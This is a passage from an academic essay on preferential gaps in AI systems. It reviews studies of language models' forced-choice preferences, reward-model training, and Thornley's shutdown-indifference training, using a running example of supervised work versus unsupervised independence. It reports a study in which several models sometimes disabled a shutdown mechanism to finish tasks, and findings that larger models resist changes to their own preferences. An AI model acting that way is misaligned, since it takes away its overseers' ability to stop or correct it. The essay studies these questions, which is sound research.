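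For the last row, suppose the system begins with no settled weight, and each choice eliminates the weights that would have made it a mistake. Taking the course eliminates every weight above 0.6. B has a higher utility than A at all the remaining weights, so the system now prefers B to A, although it still has a gap between B and A+. Keeping A instead would have eliminated the weights below 0.6. The system would then have preferred A+ to B and had a gap between A and B. Its choice between two familiar options, both permissible, would have changed how it ranks an option it had never encountered.

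Four of the five models allow the system to take the course and then B, so observing this sequence once reveals little. A developer could learn more by giving the first choice to many fresh copies. Those with the settled preference would all take the course, while the pickers and those that rely on memory or create preferences might split. The developer could then offer the copies that took the course a choice between A and B instead of A− and B. Copies that rely on memory could take either, while copies that had created a preference would take B.

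The memory model also shows how a developer could accidentally push a system towards independence. The system had to take B only because the supervised work had become worse than something it had turned down. If the developer had restored A after cancelling the course, the system could have taken either A or B. Memory can also push a system away from independence. A system that has turned down B will refuse B−, provided that the supervised work on offer is no worse than anything it has turned down. But the system can't have turned down B unless it had a real chance to take it.

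Memory fills gaps without reversing strict preferences. If training had made the system strictly prefer A− to B, it would still have taken A− after the course was cancelled, because the extended rule never permits an option when a strictly better one is available.

All of these predictions depend on the scores B receives when it appears, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't supply scores for unfamiliar outcomes. If training has left those scores unsettled, they may depend on how someone first describes B. Two copies with the same preferences and history could then respond differently, and their earlier choices wouldn't explain the difference.

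## Evidence from language models and trained agents

Most measurements of language models' preferences come from forced choices, in which a model must pick one of two described outcomes. Researchers can use the answers to test how well a ranking predicts the model's choices, but they can't directly observe a preferential gap this way because the model has no way to report one.

### Larger models choose more decisively

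In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two possible states of the world, drawn from 500 short descriptions that ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

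They then fitted a utility model that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and its utility varies around that average from one comparison to the next. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a score into a probability (0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes about 84%).

More capable models fitted this description better. Their choices were more one-sided, and for the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Their utilities for lotteries also came closer to the expected utility of the outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the trend has continued.

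Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as "one proxy" for completeness, and they concede that decisive answers could still be random arrangements. Another weakness of the proxy is that completeness allows indifference. An agent indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and the lowest possible decisiveness score. An agent with many gaps in its preferences could score highly if it chose by some habit, such as always choosing the outcome that involves less change.

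Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. But the main score combines the axioms, so it could rise because of fewer preference cycles or more consistent choices between lotteries, with no change in completeness.

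### What a forced choice leaves out

Suppose a language model chooses each of two outcomes half the time. The fitted utility model gives them equal average utilities, which looks like indifference, but an agent with a preferential gap between the outcomes could produce the same answers.

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference. As evidence, they report that their utility model predicts other choices better when they average the answers over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. This supports the view that the models have no strict preference in these cases. But averaging would produce the same even split if the models had a preferential gap, so the better fit doesn't favour indifference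 over a gap.

One of their examples comes close to a small-improvement test. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently took the money when the amount rose to $10,000, and the car when the amount fell to $1,000. If the model were indifferent at $3,000 and preferred more money to less, it should have taken $3,100 over the car. If it had a preferential gap, it might have kept answering "A" at every amount from, for example, $2,000 to $6,000. The example includes no amounts close enough to $3,000 to distinguish indifference from a gap.

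A finer test would raise the money in small steps, as Cettolin and Riedl did with the winning balls in their urns, and record where the model's answers stop depending on the order. It would also need to check that the model reliably takes $3,100 over $3,000. Even then, inconsistent answers across a wide range of amounts might reflect noise in how the model values the car.

The utility model can reproduce the whole pattern of a gap as noise. In the running example, suppose that A (supervised work on an assigned project) and B (setting its own research agenda unsupervised) both have an average utility of 0, and that A+ (a slightly better version of A) has 0.5. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 0.1 for A and A+ but 5 for B. The system would then choose A+ over A more than 99.9% of the time, A+ over B only 54% of the time, and A over B half the time. Under the small-improvement test,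 these choices are evidence of a gap, but the utility model can fit them well while still giving B a single average utility and a place in the ranking.

If a system has a preference gap between two options, something other than preference must settle its choice. Tak and colleagues tested two tendencies that could do this. People usually value a thing more once they own it, but the models that reasoned before answering valued it less. This doesn't support the assumption that a language model will follow Bewley's inertia and keep what it has. The models also avoided options with unknown odds almost completely, which is consistent with a cautious decision rule. A system with that tendency might choose A over B because it knows less about B. Both findings come from hypothetical choices, and most of the detailed analysis used a single small model, Qwen3-4B. They also don't show that the models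 had preference gaps, because an agent with complete preferences could dislike unknown odds too.

### Testing whether one ranking is enough

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether a single noisy ranking can explain a model's inconsistent choices. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items:

- which of two jokes is funnier
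- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice
- which of two US cities has more inhabitants
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

Each task has 1,225 pairs. Every model received every pair in both orders and under four versions of the prompt, with random letters as labels.

The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, it should choose X over Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, a model that chooses X over Y 80% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time should choose X over Z at least 80% of the time, and any lower rate counts as a violation. If each item has a fixed score and the noise affects every item in the same way, the true choice rates always satisfy this condition, though rates in a finite sample may not.

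Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by how often the model chose them and estimated how large the violations would be if sampling were the only cause. The observed violations were larger in nearly all cases, and they persisted when the researchers held the prompt and the order fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

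This result is consistent with the low rate of cycles in the earlier study, because the new condition is stricter. A model could choose X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time and X over Z only 60% of the time. These choices contain no cycle, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity. The two studies also used different models and items.

The test also cannot rule out a single ranking with unequal noise, because it assumes that all outcomes are equally noisy. Chawla and colleagues list the utility model from *Utility Engineering* among those that treat inconsistency as noise around one ranking, but that model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Such a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity. In the example where B is very noisy, the system chooses A+ over A almost always and A over B half the time, but A+ over B only 54% of the time.

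A system with stable gaps would also fail the test. If it always chooses A+ over A but chooses at random between A and B and between A+ and B, it chooses A+ over B 50 percentage points less often than the test requires. The violations therefore have at least three possible explanations: unequal noise, gaps, and several competing rankings. Chawla and colleagues developed only the explanation based on competing rankings.

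### How many rankings the models seem to contain

Their model contains up to five complete rankings. For each comparison, it draws one at random, with fixed weights, and makes a noisy choice according to that ranking. The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings. Two equally weighted rankings count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
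|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Human answers to the moral dilemmas gave an effective number of rankings of 2.57. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women and was similar to Gemma 4 31B's single ranking. A second, with a weight of 26%, favored doctors and executives instead.

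The mixture usually predicted choices between held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The exact counts of rankings are less certain. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings accurately but did worse with five, the most the model allows, so a count of 4.89 may show only that there are many rankings. The fit for Qwen 2.5 on the moral dilemmas was also numerically unreliable. A count of 1.00 doesn't show that one ranking explains all of a model's choices, since Gemma 4 31B had that count and still violated strong stochastic transitivity on the moral dilemmas, by about 3 percentage points more than sampling would explain.

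A high count also doesn't necessarily reflect competing values. The population task has correct answers, yet OLMo 3 7B had an effective count of 4.86 on it. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute such cases to persistent confusion about particular items. If they are right, a model that doesn't know what B involves could also produce several rankings.

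The procedure also discards answers that might have revealed gaps. The mixture counts a refusal to choose as a 50% chance of each option, and the researchers removed any answer they couldn't read as choosing one. Human judges of the jokes could reply that neither was funnier, but the researchers left out those replies too.

### A mixture differs from a set that must agree

The mixture and a set of utility functions both contain several rankings, but they use them differently. Suppose one ranking puts B above A and another puts A above B. If the mixture gives them weights of 70% and 30%, and there is no other noise, the system chooses B 70% of the time. The model that Dubra and colleagues studied ranks one option above another only when every function agrees, so it leaves A and B unranked and doesn't predict how often the system will choose either.

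A choice among three options can distinguish these two cases, as in the earlier example with the poor compromise, but Chawla and colleagues offered only two options at a time.

Their model also draws a new ranking for each comparison, so its good predictions don't show that a language model follows one ranking throughout a conversation. Researchers could test this by checking whether answers within a single conversation are more consistent with each other than answers from separate conversations. If they are, a system might consistently favour supervision in one conversation and independence in the next.

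### Models judging other people's preferences

Two papers from August 2026 test how models reason about someone else's preferences. They don't measure the models' own preferences, but they reveal problems that could affect any attempt to ask a model about B.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person choosing a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In one question, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In another, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another offer. Suppose a model's answers to the first question are $300 for one room and $400 for another. If both rooms cost $250, its answer to the second question should be $100.

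The researchers asked each model 300 questions 15 times each, and checked whether any assignment of dollar values to the items could reproduce the average answers. They divided each model's questions into nine groups. For five of the models, no assignment fit the answers in any group, and for Qwen 3.6 27B, none fit in four of the groups. The typical error after the best fit was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but between 19% and 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

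Averaging over repeated questions doesn't remove these errors. As with Tversky's beach programmes, the form of the question changes the answer. Asking for an exact price at which the person is indifferent also assumes that their preferences are complete. A person with incomplete preferences may have a range of prices instead, and different questions could lead a model to different points in that range. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because a model with a poor sense of money would also give inconsistent answers.

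Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four models questions about other agents' preferences, sometimes with too little information to determine the answer. In those cases accuracy fell sharply, to near zero in several settings. When asked to compare two bundles of items that the stated preferences left unranked, the models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle contained one item and the other 20. Their answers rarely included the assumption behind this choice.

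Giving models an explicit option to answer that there wasn't enough information helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer when the preferences did settle the question. A developer could face similar problems with a questionnaire about B. The model may invent a rule to produce an answer if "I have no preference" isn't an option, but may choose that option just because it is there if the developer adds it.

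In these experiments, an answer was undetermined because the model lacked information about someone's preferences. In a preference gap, by contrast, there would be no ranking even with full information. A model that overlooks missing information might still report its own preference gaps accurately, but these results give little reason to expect that.

### How training on forced comparisons fills gaps

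Developers also use forced choices to train language models. In a common method, they generate pairs of answers and ask human annotators which one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model that scores each answer, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that annotators usually can't say that two answers are incomparable.

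Consider a short answer, a slightly improved short answer and a long answer. Annotators always prefer the improved short answer to the original, but have a gap between the long answer and each of the short ones, so they choose at random. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))),

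where r is the score. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.76 for the improved short answer, 0 for the long one and −0.76 for the original.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Improved short over original short | 100% | 82% |
| Improved short over long | 50% | 68% |
| Long over original short | 50% | 68% |

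The reward model ranks the long answer between the two short ones, although the annotators ranked it against neither. This ranking is a completion of the annotators' preferences because it keeps their one strict preference and adds the two that were missing. A language model trained to maximise this score is rewarded for favouring the improved short answer over the long one, a preference no annotator had. Different proportions of comparisons, or a different improved version, could have changed the long answer's position in the ranking.

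Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot can act, do nothing, or let a person decide whether it should go ahead. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn. They prove that if the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under human supervision. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the person wants.

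A person who must repeatedly choose between incomparable options may answer differently each time without making a mistake. The robot sees these changes as mistakes, so it may conclude that its own judgment is better than the person's and have less reason to let the person decide. The authors therefore argue that the robot's model of the person should allow incomplete preferences. That would help the robot recognise gaps in people's preferences, but it wouldn't show whether the robot's own preferences had gaps.

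### Training an agent to have gaps

Thornley's shutdown proposal aims to create particular gaps in an agent's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues summarise the problem it starts from: an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that discriminates enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

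Thornley wants to avoid both by having the agent form preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent can prefer making three coins by noon to making one coin by noon, if it shuts down at noon either way. But it should have no preference between one coin with shutdown at noon and three coins with shutdown at midnight. It should still have no preference if either outcome is improved, even by a large amount. Otherwise, the agent would resist shutdown whenever staying on led to a good enough outcome.

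The training method gives the agent a series of short rounds. In each round, the agent collects coins and chooses between an early and a late shutdown. The reward depends on the share of available coins the agent collects at its chosen round length, so collecting all ten coins at one length earns no more than collecting the only coin at another. The reward also shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length, and the agent can't remember its earlier choices.

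In a simplified version with two rounds, each round is worth 1 if the agent collects every available coin. The second round is worth only 0.9 if the agent repeats its earlier choice of length. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.9. If it instead chooses the early shutdown with probability p in each round, its average total is

2 − 0.1(p² + (1 − p)²).

The agent earns the most, 1.95, at p = 0.5, so the best available policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

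Thornley and colleagues used this kind of reward to train small agents that move around a grid, collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to choose between episode lengths with nearly equal probability, while collecting nearly all the coins available at each length. Later experiments used the same kind of reward to train larger networks and a language model, which also chose randomly between lengths in test cases outside the training set.

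By Thornley's definition, these agents lack a preference between the lengths because they sometimes choose each. Someone who takes preferences to be judgments could object that the reward has only taught the agents to randomise. The differing numbers of coins help to answer this objection, because an indifferent agent that valued coins would favour whichever length had more of them, while these agents are trained to ignore the difference. But choosing randomly between lengths doesn't ensure that an agent leaves the shutdown button alone, so the proposal also needs the principle of Timestep Dominance described earlier.

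Benavoli and colleagues question whether gaps in preferences are necessary. They derive the impossibility result from the assumption that preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task. The result no longer follows if what counts as best depends on whether the person has asked for shutdown. They propose giving a shutdown request absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task outweighs it. This keeps the agent's preferences complete but gives up continuity, the axiom that rules out infinitely important considerations. They acknowledge that such conditional preferences are hard to learn from comparisons.

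An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues suggests that present training doesn't reliably produce this priority. The researchers gave language models several tasks and warned them that starting the next one would cause a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. For most models, an instruction to allow shutdown worked less well in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

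Neither proposal determines a system's attitude to B. Thornley's preferential gaps hold between outcomes with different shutdown times, so a system trained this way could still strictly prefer unsupervised work to supervised work of the same length. The other proposal gives shutdown requests absolute priority, which has no effect when nobody makes one.

### New combinations and new kinds of option

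Several of these experiments include options that had never been available to the systems. *Utility Engineering* includes outcomes such as becoming chief technology officer of Google and a world in which AIs may legally own property. Models ranked these fairly consistently. But their training data covered companies and property, and the choices were hypothetical, so the results are evidence only about the models' attitudes to descriptions of these outcomes.

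The same study tested how models regard changes to their own preferences. When a model favoured one outcome over another, the researchers had it evaluate a future in which it would favour the other. Larger models objected more to reversals of their stronger preferences. This fits the earlier argument that an agent has reason to protect its strict preferences. The experiment didn't test how models regard acquiring a preference where they had none, which is the case that matters for a gap.

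Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well models' past choices predict new ones. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The goal was to benefit a patient, a community or an engineering team, so the choices reflect judgments about what would serve others. The researchers used 400 problems of each kind to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, then predicted its choices in 100 new problems. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time.

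This supports the earlier argument that a system might form a settled preference about B by combining its attitudes to B's separate features. But the test problems contained only new combinations of familiar attributes. Choices among supervised tasks can't show how much weight a system gives to lasting independence, as in the earlier example of the network with an untrained weight.

A developer could ask the system how much independence would matter to it, but Freedman and Toni's results are a reason to treat the answer with caution. They asked each model to name the attribute that mattered most in each choice. The answer matched the attribute that best explained the choice, according to the fitted weights, only 61% of the time. The fitted weights may be wrong, but the models' explanations were a poor guide to the pattern in their choices, even for attributes they had weighed hundreds of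 times.
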